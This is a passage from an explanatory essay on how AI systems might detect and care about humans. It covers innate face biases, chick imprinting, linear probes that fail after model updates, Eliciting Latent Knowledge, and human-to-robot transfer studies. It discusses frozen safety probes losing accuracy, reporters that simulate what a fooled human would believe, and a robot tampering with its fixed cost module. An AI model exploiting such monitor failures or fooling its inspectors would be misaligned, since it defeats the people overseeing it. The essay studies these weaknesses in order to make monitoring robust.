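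Researchers still disagree about whether the inborn bias has anything to do with faces. *Face Processing in Early Development* (2022) describes the top-heavy hypothesis, under which newborns prefer any pattern with more elements in its upper half because the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field is more sensitive. One study found that newborns preferred top-heavy patterns whether or not they were faces. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* (2018), that preference disappears by three months, when infants prefer only faces. Another theory attributes the bias to newborns' limited ability to combine the images from their two eyes. Engineers built a robot with this limitation, and it reproduced some of the 1991 results, though Johnson, Senju and Tomalski doubt that such theories explain everything. *Face detection mechanisms* (2024) recommends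 comparing faces with upside-down and asymmetric versions to distinguish between the explanations. It also reports that newly hatched chicks and tortoises prefer face-like patterns.

The dispute matters less for the third view than for developmental psychology. A bias towards top-heavy patterns could still direct infants to faces, as long as faces are the most common top-heavy things near them. If newborns have only this bias, the case for learning is stronger, because infants acquire the concept of a face with help from a bias that doesn't contain it. But their learning would also depend heavily on their surroundings.

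### Chicks that follow boxes

Morton and Johnson took their theory from research on filial imprinting, in which young birds learn to recognise and follow the first conspicuous object they see after hatching. Chicks in the wild always imprint on their mother, but in a laboratory without a hen they will imprint on almost any conspicuous moving object larger than a matchbox, including red boxes and blue balls. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (2021) reports that as little as 15 minutes of exposure can be enough for a chick to imprint.

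Experimenters found evidence of two systems here too. When they damaged a region of the forebrain called the IMM, chicks that had imprinted on a red box largely lost their preference for it, but chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed hen were only mildly affected. Johnson and the neuroscientist Gabriel Horn then raised chicks in the dark and let them choose between a stuffed hen and objects made by cutting up and jumbling a hen's pelt. The chicks were drawn to the features of the head and neck in their proper arrangement. The heads of other bird species attracted them just as well, so the bias can only distinguish a hen from the other things a chick is likely to meet in its first few days.

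Later experiments complicated this account. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (2019) points out that the evidence about the head was mostly indirect. For example, chicks had shown no preference between a whole stuffed hen and a hen's head mounted on a box. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* (2017) compared three breeds. Over the whole test, two breeds seemed to have no preference for a stuffed hen over a scrambled one. In the first five minutes, however, the chicks as a group preferred the stuffed hen, with no significant difference between breeds.

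The obvious objection to relying on a crude aid is that the learner may learn the wrong thing. A chick can learn to follow a red box even though its learning system works and it can tell that box from other objects. Similarly, a detector meant to steer an AI towards people could leave it attached to posters, avatars or mannequins if it met those first.

Supporters of the third view can reply that this failure happens only when an experimenter removes the hen. Chicks also form stronger preferences for objects they were already inclined to approach. *The power of innate* (2022) reports that once a chick prefers a naturalistic object, exposure to a less naturalistic one does not easily reverse that preference. The inborn bias therefore makes a correct attachment more stable than a mistaken one.

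The reply is reasonable for chicks, because they evolved with a hen reliably present. Engineers can't count on anything similar unless they arrange it. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* notes that language models have mostly observed text written by people rather than the physical world. The timing of the input may also matter. Maurer reports in *Visual Development* that babies born with dense cataracts develop differently even when doctors treat them within the first few months.

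### How a crude detector could train a drive

The genome has to produce both the ability to recognise people and the separate tendency to care about them. Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that it can't do so directly. Researchers find it hard to locate the concept of a tree in a trained neural network. The genome would have similar trouble locating a concept such as death in the brain, because the concept forms during a person's life and probably won't form in a predictable place. Evolution therefore couldn't have specified a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Turner infers that the genome can't hard-code many human values and biases.

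This supports both of the last two views. It confirms that attaching a goal to a learned concept is hard, as people who think robotics has deferred the problem argue. But most people come to care about other people, so an indirect route must exist, and it may be fairly simple. A reply to *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's wider theory, guesses that describing the brain's inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing an adult's desires would take millions or billions.

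Steve Byrnes of the Astera Institute proposes an indirect route to the concept of a person in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that the genome specifies, which contains crude detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking. When a detector fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A small learning system learns to predict the flag from whatever concepts are active in the rest of the brain. Eventually its prediction can switch on the flag by itself, so that thinking about an absent friend has a similar effect to seeing one. The genome has to specify the detectors and the wiring, but not where the concept of a person will form. This is compatible with Turner's argument, which rules out only the direct route.

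The learned predictor could become more accurate than the detector that trains it. Suppose the detector fires on 80% of the occasions when a person is present and, at random, on 5% of all others. A predictor that minimises its average squared error will learn to output 0.8 when the concept of a person is active and 0.05 when it isn't. Any threshold between those values then separates people from everything else as accurately as the brain's own concept does. But if the detector also fires on 80% of encounters with dolls, the predictor will learn to output 0.8 for dolls too. Learning averages out the detector's random errors but reproduces its consistent ones, as it did for the chicks that followed boxes.

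Byrnes expects inborn detectors to make consistent errors. One that evolved to notice venomous spiders would also fire at centipedes, and would miss an odd-looking spider that kept still. He adds that the brain has to connect the detector's signal to the right thought. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, the predictor might learn to react to the singer. Byrnes suggests that the detector first forces the person's attention onto the spider, and the predictor learns only while they are paying attention to what they see.

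Engineers could copy this arrangement. A person detector would supply labels for training a readout, a small function that computes from an AI's latent state whether a person is present. Once trained, the readout could also check predicted futures for people, as LeCun's proposed drive against human pain requires. The detector would still be needed after that, because the readout would need new labels whenever further learning changed the latent states. Nothing in Byrnes's account removes the inborn detectors once learning begins, and *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (2015) describes a later version of CONSPEC that stays active throughout life.

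Byrnes says he is very confident in the detectors and predictors. His main evidence for the detectors is that nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from other things, by mating with them, fighting them or looking after them. He can only guess where in the brain the flag is, and he is much less sure about the drives that depend on it.

One of those drives would produce both compassion and spite. In Byrnes's sketch, the brain combines the flag with a signal of how the other person seems to feel and a variable that runs from friend to enemy. A friend's pleasure then feels good, and so does an enemy's suffering. An AI with the same circuit could identify every human correctly and still want some of them to suffer.

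## What happens to a fixed detector when the world model changes

A readout that finds people in a world model's latent states works only while the model keeps representing people in the same way. Further learning can change how the model represents people, even if it still represents them well.

### A readout in a rotated latent space

Suppose an encoder f turns each camera image x into a latent state z = f(x), which consists of just two numbers. Engineers train a readout that takes a weighted sum of them,

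r(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

and reports a person when the sum is at least 0.7. Training produces the weights w = (1, 0), and the engineers then fix them. An image of a worker has the latent state (1, 0), so it scores 1.0 and the readout reports a person. An image of a trolley has the latent state (0.5, −0.87). It scores 0.5, and the readout correctly reports nobody.

Now the engineers retrain the world model on new data, and the latent space rotates by 60 degrees. The worker's latent state becomes (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5, so the readout misses them. The trolley's becomes (1, 0), which scores 1.0. A robot that relied on this readout would stop for the trolley and keep driving towards the worker.

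The model still represents both as well as it did before. A rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so the two latent states are just as far apart, and a readout with the weights (0.5, 0.87) would give the original scores. Ordinary training doesn't prevent the rotation. If the rest of the model adjusts to match, the model predicts exactly the same camera images, so its training score doesn't change.

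This failure is milder than that of the diamond maximiser, whose new model had no objects of type 6. Here the new model still contains the information, as the theorem about natural latents would suggest, but the readout uses the wrong direction to extract it.

### How much real updates change

Most experiments on this use language models. Engineers train readouts like the one above, called linear probes, on a model's internal activations, often to flag harmful requests. The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

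*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The test prompts were hard to classify by vocabulary. They included, for example, questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.027.

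In the example with the worker, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the score by cos θ, which is 0.87 for 30 degrees. Tsatsos showed that a probe would keep the same fraction of the separation between two round clouds of data. On the reasoning models, the probes kept between 88% and 98% of the separation, always more than cos θ. Real latent states have thousands of dimensions, and only movement along a probe's weights changes its score, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the scores.

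*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a larger change in OLMo, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each stage of training. The probe's direction turned by about 44 degrees between the base checkpoint and the later ones in the smaller model, and by about 34 degrees in the larger model. It turned by less than 4 degrees among the later checkpoints. A 44-degree turn would give the worker a score of 0.72, just above the threshold. The 60-degree turn in the example is larger than any of these measured changes.

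However, AUC measures only how a probe ranks examples, and a robot has to decide whether to stop. If an update lowered every score by 0.4, the AUC would stay the same, but the worker would score 0.6 and the readout would miss them. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested this by freezing the threshold as well as the probe. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version.

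When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe went from catching 74% of harmful prompts to catching 37%, while its AUC barely moved, from 0.978 to 0.973. This is the closest real counterpart to the rotation example. Another update instead raised false alarms from 1% to 15%. False alarms at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim could explain most of these changes by how far the average score had moved and how much the scores had spread out.

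Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a narrower set of data, can also damage the ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran 2,520 tests with frozen probes on two models, counting a probe as unusable if its AUC fell below 0.70. Storing a model's weights at lower precision did little harm and made no probe unusable in 840 tests. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC, and about one in seven became unusable. Among probes for personal information, the most fragile kind, 57% had a large drop, compared with 8% of those that predict whether the model should refuse a request. Duan suggests that fine details are easier to displace than broad categories.

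Results are mixed for models that are still in training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on small models fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps. But in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one kind of probe, trained at step 200,000 to predict how well a model would perform, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. Another kind's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. An AI that keeps learning after deployment would be in a similar position, but these results don't support a general rule about how long probes on it would keep working.

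The experiment closest to a robot's situation is in Nijjer (2026), *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*. The agent learns a world model from images of small grid worlds and uses futures imagined by the model to train an actor, the part that chooses actions. The actor reads latent states, much as a person readout would. Nijjer froze an actor that had learned one task, then trained the world model on another. In three runs, the actor's score on the first task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 out of 1. The agent wasn't replaying its old experience in this test, so the world model probably lost information about the first task as well as rearranging it.

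### Detecting people in images instead

The simplest way to protect a detector from changes in the latent space is to give it the camera image. The image format stays the same no matter how the world model changes, so the robots described earlier can use the same person detector for years.

No camera has recorded an imagined future, so the detector would need generated images of it. Some world models, including Nijjer's, have a decoder that turns latent states back into images. The decoder also has to change when the latent space does, but it can learn from ordinary camera footage without anyone labelling people.

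Rendering predicted futures as images and checking each one for people is slow. If a robot compares 1,000 plans of 15 steps each, it has 15,000 images to check. A fast body-recovery system that takes 65 milliseconds per image would need about 16 minutes. A linear readout would need only one weighted sum for each state. Comparing fewer or shorter plans would save time, but the robot would then consider fewer ways to avoid a person.

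Images also leave out people the camera can't see. If somebody walks behind a rack, a good world model will still represent them and predict where they will come out. But an image of the next second shows only the rack, so a detector that runs on images would find no one. A readout on latent states could still detect the person.

### Refitting the readout

Engineers can instead keep the readout on the latent states and retrain it after each update. In the rotation example, this would replace the weights (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.87). Retraining usually works if the latent states still contain the information. Duan found that retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost.

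Refitting needs labelled examples, but not always new ones. The labels are attached to the images, so engineers can run their old labelled images through the new encoder and fit the readout to the results. They need new labels for situations the old images don't cover, such as a new building or unfamiliar work clothes. An AI that revises its world model after every action would also have to refit the readout continually, without waiting for people to check it.

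The number of labels needed depends on the model as well as the readout. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a probe fitted with a million labels had an error of 0.286 on the smaller OLMo-3 model after 10,000 training steps, but 0.111 on the released base model. Continued training can therefore make a property easier to read, even if it also changes where the model represents that property.

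Several researchers have tried to repair readouts without labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled inputs through the old and new models, then fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations z as closely as possible onto the old ones. The frozen probe h then takes Az as its input instead of z. In the rotation example, A would turn every latent state back by 60 degrees. In one set of tests, this method repaired all 111 probes that needed it. When Duan fitted the matrices to mismatched inputs, they made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations for the same input.

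De Blanc's proposal for ontological crises has the same structure, but it needed a search program to find the translation. Duan's version is easier because both models can process the same inputs and the new model is a modified copy of the old one. Both proposals have the same limitation. If the new model learns to distinguish lifelike androids from people but the old one didn't, translating the new model's states back into the old space may erase the distinction.

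Dingeto likewise restored probes in all nine cases with a label-free map, but a rotation alone recovered only about half of what they had lost. Real changes therefore involve stretching and mixing as well as rotation. A label-free map can restore a probe's ranking without restoring its decisions. Shire and Kim found that one type of map left the false-alarm rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. Another type, limited to rotations and reflections, did so in 13 of 27.

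Keeping the probe and recalculating its threshold on stored harmless prompts worked much better, bringing false alarms back to within 2% of the target rate. Engineers could do the same for a person readout with stored images of empty rooms. That would control how often the robot stops for nothing, but not how often it misses somebody, which is the more dangerous error. To measure misses, they would still need images known to contain people.

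Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoided translating between models. They described each example by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference examples. A rotation turns the activations of the example and the references by the same amount, so the angles between them stay the same. In the earlier example, the angle between the worker's latent state and that of a reference image of another worker would not change, and a readout based on that angle would keep working.

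The method also works across independently trained models. On average, probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them to another model. On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUC for predicting the right answer hardly changed, from 0.962 to 0.959. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it fell from 0.891 to 0.725, although probes trained on the new models did well. These results are evidence for the third view, that different learners arrive at similar concepts. In some cases, though, two models both contain the information but organise it too differently for the same probe to work on both.

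Refitting a detector can't restore information that the model has lost. Such loss is a risk for robots that run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Developers made one such model, *OpenVLA*, by training a vision-language model to control robots. In *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025), ordinary training on robot actions substantially reduced the accuracy of newly fitted probes on a general set of image categories. Better probe weights wouldn't have helped, because the model's features had become less informative.

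### Restricting what the model may change

Engineers can also train the world model in a way that keeps the readout working. One method is to penalise changes in the readout's score on a set of stored images x₁, x₂ and so on:

total loss = prediction loss + λ Σᵢ [r(f_new(xᵢ)) − r(f_old(xᵢ))]²

With a large λ, the model can't rotate its latent states in a way that lowers the worker's score to 0.5, but it can still change them in any direction that doesn't affect the score. In a space with thousands of dimensions, holding one direction fixed may restrict the model very little. The bigger problem is that the penalty also preserves the readout's mistakes. If the old readout counted a mannequin as a person, the new model would have to keep the mannequin's score high even after learning that it is plastic.

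Freezing the whole world model is the extreme version. When Nijjer tried this, the agent never learned its second task, because it could only imagine situations from the first. Nijjer did only one run and stopped it early, but the result is unsurprising for an agent that learns to act entirely in imagination.

Letting the readout and the world model learn together is less restrictive. Nijjer's agent had a readout that predicted rewards and kept training on stored experience from every earlier task. After the agent had learned four tasks in a row, its actor had forgotten one of them, even though the actor had also kept training. The readout could still distinguish success from failure on that task about as well as when the agent first learned it. A robot could similarly have a working readout for people but stop acting on its output.

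Dingeto measured how much a small language model's predictions worsen when it is trained to keep chosen content readable from its activations. Dingeto trained extra readouts alongside the model to detect which words from a list were present, and penalized the model when its activations did not support them. With 64 words, this raised the AUC of newly fitted probes from about 0.8 to at least 0.97. The model assigned about 1% less probability to the correct next piece of text, which could be due to chance. With 512 words and a stronger penalty, the reduction was between 13% and 18%.

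In robots, restricting how far training changes a model's representations may even improve the model. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) compared a model's text representations before and after robot training, with a similarity of 1 meaning no change. Ordinary training reduced the similarity to 0.34. A method that anchored the model to its earlier representations kept it at 0.91, and also made information about the right movement easier to read than any other method tested. The alignment method in *Don't Blind Your VLA* also left the model's visual features more informative than before robot training. In both cases, the restriction protected knowledge that the new training would otherwise have overwritten. It is less clear what would happen if the new data contradicted the old concept.

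### The immutable module

LeCun's proposed machine has this conflict. Its intrinsic cost, which contains the drive against human pain, can't change, while the perception and world model that supply its input keep learning. Byrnes, who wrote a critique of the design, initially described the cost module as reading raw sensor data. A commenter said it seems to read latent variables instead. Byrnes replied that he had considered this, and asked how an immutable module was supposed to work when the latent variables kept changing.

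He also thought that reading latent states would make labelling much harder, because a latent state includes how the AI is thinking about a scene as well as what is in it. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the label should perhaps depend on which of these the AI is thinking about, and a person can't tell that from a list of numbers.

Another participant, Roman Leventov, answered that immutability is a matter of degree. Engineers can think of an immutable module as one that learns very slowly, because they revise it only between versions of the AI. They could also slow the world model's learning so that everything depending on it has time to adapt. People also need to keep up with the AI's way of thinking, so Leventov suggested that the most abstract levels of the world model might have to stay nearly unchanged for five years at a time.

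This would make the problem manageable, but mostly because the machine would no longer revise its high-level concepts while in use. Engineers could retest it between versions, which already works for robots. LeCun wanted a machine that adapts to its surroundings as it operates, and this one could do so only through lower-level learning.

H-JEPA is the world model in LeCun's design. Leventov's follow-up, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, proposes an "Altruism Controller", which records how much the social drives usually contribute to decisions in each kind of situation. If a plan depends unusually heavily on other drives, such as saving energy, the controller makes the machine reconsider it.

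Such a controller could help with a rotated latent space. If the human-pain term suddenly stopped responding to people, its contribution would drop, and the controller might detect the drop. But it couldn't find where the new model represents people. If the term failed gradually, the controller might also learn to treat the lower contribution as normal. Leventov acknowledges that the controller could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could alter even the immutable module. Further parts of the proposal would judge plans by the standards of ethics, mathematics and other disciplines. One commenter couldn't see what code anyone would write to implement those parts.

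### What labels cannot tell apart

Anyone who refits a readout assumes that if it agrees with the labels, it tracks the right thing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why it might not. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose video looks best. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. The predictor must represent the theft in some way to predict the video correctly, so Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor represents.

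People can train the reporter on scenes they understand, but two different reporters would give the same answers on those scenes. The direct translator reads the diamond's location from the predictor's model and puts it in human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, and people can't label those scenes correctly.

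A pose detector that fits a human skeleton to a shop mannequin has the same problem. Suppose the engineers add a readout to the robot's world model, which has tracked the mannequin for an hour and predicts that it will never move. They train the readout on 1,000 labelled images, including ten of mannequins that the annotators mistook for people. A readout that reports what an annotator would see matches all 1,000 labels, while one that reports living people matches only 990, so training favours the first. If the engineers remove the ten images, both readouts match every remaining label, so the labels can't be used to choose between them.

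If annotators touched each mannequin, their labels would be correct and would rule out the mistaken readout. Training could still produce a readout that reports what someone who had touched the object would believe, but it would be wrong only where even close inspection would fail. That is probably good enough for a warehouse robot, but much less reassuring for an AI whose plans might change what its inspectors see.

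Experiments with language models have produced milder versions of both errors. Tsatsos tested the probes on prompts from a different source, including harmless ones that sounded harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these harmless prompts, so they partly detected the appearance of harm, as a pose detector responds to the appearance of a person.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied whether models can tell if a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes on the models' activations distinguished human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers often ranked them the wrong way round. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data of one group of models. Their answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages, and a probe trained only on news made the same error there. Even with correct labels, the models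 learned a rule that failed on a different kind of text.

Laubrock also found that when models judged whether negated statements were true, probes could detect the truth almost perfectly in every model, including several base models that answered badly. Further training corrected those models' answers. A model can therefore contain the right information even when its answers are wrong. This is encouraging for anyone trying to build a direct translator, which depends on that information being there.

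### Is the right readout simpler?

One reply is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and the direct translator ought to be simpler. It only has to locate the world model's representation of people, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how a person interprets a scene. Engineers could strengthen this tendency by penalising complicated readouts.

Christiano and colleagues answer that the human simulator has a fixed size, while the translator may have to grow with the AI's world model. Their example is a reporter that must count the people in a room. If the predictor represents the world as molecules, then atoms, then fields, counting people takes more and more calculation. They concede that this example isn't particularly realistic and think such deep changes in physics are unlikely. They worry more about messy models whose workings don't correspond to any human concepts.

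Today's linear probes give the simplicity argument more support, because a single weighted sum can often read a property from a model with billions of weights. A probe that small can't contain a model of an annotator's mind. It could report an annotator's opinion only if the world model already represented that opinion, and a warehouse robot's model might not. But a weighted sum can easily pick out things shaped like a human, which is probably a simpler property than being alive. Simplicity may therefore rule out a probe that models the annotator, but not one that counts mannequins as human.

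Another option is to penalize computing time, since looking up an answer should be quicker than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues think this could still fail if the training scenes are easy to interpret, because the simulation would then be quick too. They consider this penalty more promising than the simplicity penalty, and suggest looking for training data that would make simulating a person slow.

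Engineers could also make the reporter use information from early in the predictor's calculation, before the predictor has computed what the camera will show. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, while a human simulator normally needs the predicted video first. However, if a thief disables the camera first, the predictor may compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it. A reporter could then answer "safe" early and be wrong.

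People can also look for inconsistencies. If two scenes are almost identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions it only there is probably simulating what a person would notice. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could learn to give consistent answers, but they don't consider their argument conclusive. In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding a solution that works in the worst case at about 50%.

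Their most surprising suggestion is to penalise a reporter for working with too many different predictors. A direct translator depends on exactly how one predictor represents the world, so it should give nonsense answers after most changes to that predictor. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it keeps working as long as the predictor represents the video in the same way. A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by checking for one particular predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other.

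Even so, the suggestion is a reason to interpret the experiments on model updates cautiously. A readout may survive every update because it detects something superficial that every version represents in the same way. Tsatsos's probes kept their AUC in all eight successor models, but on the reasoning models they flagged 38% to 68% of prompts that only sounded harmful.

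## Whether scale produces a stable representation of humans

Some people expect robots to learn the concept of a human from broader training. Engineers can now test part of this idea, because they train large robot models on recordings of both robots and people. If varied training leads a model to represent a human hand and a robot gripper in the same way when they do the same job, engineers will no longer need a table of matching parts. It is less clear that such a model will also represent humans well.

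### Treating people as another kind of robot

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. They treated people as one more robot body. People wearing a camera on the head and on each wrist recorded a total of 14 hours of four household tasks. Software reconstructed their head movements and the positions of 17 points on each hand. The researchers used points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger to compute the hand's position and orientation, and treated changes in these as the equivalent of a gripper's movements. They also labelled each short step in words.

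They then fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of these recordings and recordings of a robot doing the most similar task. From both kinds of recording, the model learned to predict the next movements and the description of the next step. The training objective did not reward it for representing people and robots in similar ways.

In each task, the robot had to deal with something that only the human recordings covered:

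| Task | Covered only by human recordings | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting bottles on a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Objects such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into two cartons | The rule of sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg task had the most striking result. Without the human recordings, the robot could pick up eggs but chose between the cartons at random, so its score of 57% was close to chance. With the recordings, it placed four more eggs correctly on average. But each score comes from only 20 to 40 trials. The gain of 25 percentage points on the dresser task has a standard error of 10 to 15 points, so it would be weak evidence by itself.

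In the main experiment, Kareer and colleagues compared six models that had different training before fine-tuning. One was a vision-language model with no robot training. Four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, and the last had also trained on data from other types of robot. They fine-tuned one copy of each model with the human recordings and another without them.

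At 0% and 25%, the human recordings did not help. On the dresser task, they did not help even at 50% and may have done harm. At 75% and 100% the gains were large, and they grew further when the pretraining included other robots. On the egg task, more pretraining soon stopped improving the robot-only model but made the human recordings much more useful.

The researchers also plotted the models' internal representations with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions so that near neighbours tend to stay together. Without robot pretraining, human and robot recordings formed separate clusters. The clusters overlapped more as pretraining became more diverse.

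### What the plot and the hand tracker leave open

This is good evidence that scale reduces the need for a mapping, but engineers still supplied part of the mapping. They needed a hand tracker, which is a human-identification prior. They also chose which points on a human hand should correspond to a gripper, and roughly matched the formats of human and robot movements. They left gripper opening and closing out of the human data because it is hard to estimate how open a human hand is, so the model learned this from robots alone.

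The plot is weaker evidence than the task scores. Each point is an average over the model's first 200 outputs, which Kareer and colleagues say correspond roughly to the task. Human and robot points may therefore overlap because the model recognises egg sorting in both.

Groups that overlap in such a plot can also be easy to tell apart. Suppose a model describes each recording with 1,000 independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. Human and robot recordings have the same averages except on one number, where the averages differ by 6. Two human recordings are typically 44.7 apart, and a human and a robot recording are typically 45.1 apart, so a plot based on distances would probably mix the two groups together. But a readout that used only the number that differs, with a threshold halfway between the two averages, would be wrong about once in 740 cases.

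### Whether alignment has to be trained in

*SALA* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that human and robot representations hardly aligned in a different kind of system, a latent action model trained to compare two video frames and summarise the change between them in a short code. A decoder then reconstructs the later frame's visual features from the earlier frame and the code. This method needs no hand tracking, but each code only has to capture the change in its own clip, so nothing connects the code for a person's action with the code for a robot's.

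To test the codes, the team took human clips of 56 tasks that also appeared in their robot data. For each clip, they looked up the robot clip with the most similar code. With codes learned by reconstruction, the matched robot clip showed the same task 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.7% for a randomly chosen clip.

The team then added a loss based on written descriptions of the clips. A text encoder measures how similar the description of human clip i is to the description of each robot clip j, and turns the results into weights Pᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The similarities between the codes give another set of weights, Qᵢⱼ. For each human clip, the loss is

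L = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ

For example, one clip shows a person grasping a cup, and three robot clips show a robot grasping a bottle, placing a cup and wiping a table. The descriptions might give the robot clips weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the human code is equally similar to all three robot codes, the loss is 1.10. Training reduces the loss by moving the human code towards the code for grasping a bottle, and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.80 when Q equals P. This loss changes only the human codes, because the robot codes have to stay useful for controlling a real robot.

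With this addition, the retrieved clip showed the same task 34.2% of the time. Searching by the descriptions found the same task 55% of the time, so the codes captured a good part of what the text could provide. Reconstruction alone produced some alignment between two simulated robot arms filmed from the same viewpoint in the same workspace. For these arms, the retrieved clip showed the same action 41.3% of the time without the added loss and 78.2% with it.

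The SALA and π0.5 results are compatible. Kareer and colleagues had no loss that compared people with robots, but their model had to output human and robot movements in a similar format. A person and a robot reaching for an egg therefore required similar outputs. Jin and colleagues' human clips had no movement labels. Alignment may need its own training signal only when engineers don't give both bodies a common output format. The two models also differed in size and pretraining, so other explanations are possible.

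When data are scarce, an explicit mapping between human and robot movements helps even when both share a common output. In *ImMimic*, Liu, Shin and colleagues used five robot demonstrations and 100 human ones for each task. They converted the human hand movements into robot movements, paired each moment with similar moments in the robot demonstrations, and trained on blends of the two. Across 16 combinations of robot hand and task, this did better than simply mixing the data in ten and equally well in six. One gripper's success rate at picking up and placing a cube, measured over ten trials, rose from 40% to 100%, but stayed at 40% when the blended pairs were chosen at random. *HARP-VLA* (2026) also describes training a model to align human and robot representations, using paired recordings of a person and a robot and a loss that draws the robot's representation towards the human one.

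In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied the human data from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. They used a common format for human and robot wrist and fingertip movements. They trained vision-language-action models, which predict only movements, and world-action models, which also predict future video and so include a world model.

Both models' errors in predicting the robot's wrist position were between 10% and 20% lower with all the human data than with 1% of it. Their predictions of wrist rotation and finger positions didn't consistently improve, so the models mainly learned large movements from people. On simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the first model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the second. With 240 trials per score, either rise could be due to chance.

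Yuan and colleagues also measured how far apart the models kept people and robots:

R = ‖μ_human − μ_robot‖ / σ

Here μ is the average of a group's visual features, and σ is how widely the features spread within the groups. As the human data grew, R fell in the model that predicts only movements, but it didn't consistently fall in any of the four layers examined in the model that also predicts video. The researchers suggest that the second model has to retain the visual differences between human and robot hands to predict what the camera will show.

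This measure has the same weakness as the t-SNE plot. In the example with 1,000 numbers, R would be only about 0.19, even though a readout could separate the two groups almost perfectly.

*EgoWAM* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. A model trained only to imitate represented people and robots separately, while a world-action model represented them similarly. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot for one task, placing a cup on a saucer. The main versions of this world-action model predict three-dimensional motion or abstract visual features instead of pixels, which may require less information about what a hand looks like. The prediction target may therefore matter more than whether the model includes a world model.

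### The conflict between imitation and identification

When a person and a robot each pick up a cup, a system that learns by imitation should treat them as two examples of the same action. A system with the goal of keeping humans safe must treat them differently, since only one of them can be injured. This suggests an argument against counting human-to-robot transfer as support for the third view:

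1. Imitation training rewards a model for producing similar movements from human and robot recordings of the same task.
2. Features that ignore whose body is in view make this easier.
3. A goal about humans needs a feature that differs between humans and robots.
4. Therefore, success at imitation is no evidence of a better representation of humans, and it may come at the expense of one.

If imitation does come at the expense of identification, imitation training should make it harder to tell from a model's features whether a recording shows a person or a robot. In *In-N-On*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 1,000 hours of recordings of people and humanoid robots in a common format. They then trained a small network to make this distinction from the model's internal features. The network was right 100% of the time on new examples, so ordinary imitation training had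 not removed the difference.

Cai and colleagues regarded this as a fault, because a model that distinguishes the two bodies may fail to apply what it learned from one to the other. They added a classifier to identify the body and trained the features to make it fail, as in third-person imitation learning. The small network was then no more accurate than chance. With only one robot demonstration of pouring to learn from, the robot succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts instead of 3, a difference that could easily be luck.

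Imitation alone therefore doesn't have to destroy the distinction, but engineers can deliberately remove it and have a reason to. A model can still succeed at imitation without any feature for humans that a goal could use.

### Keeping both kinds of feature

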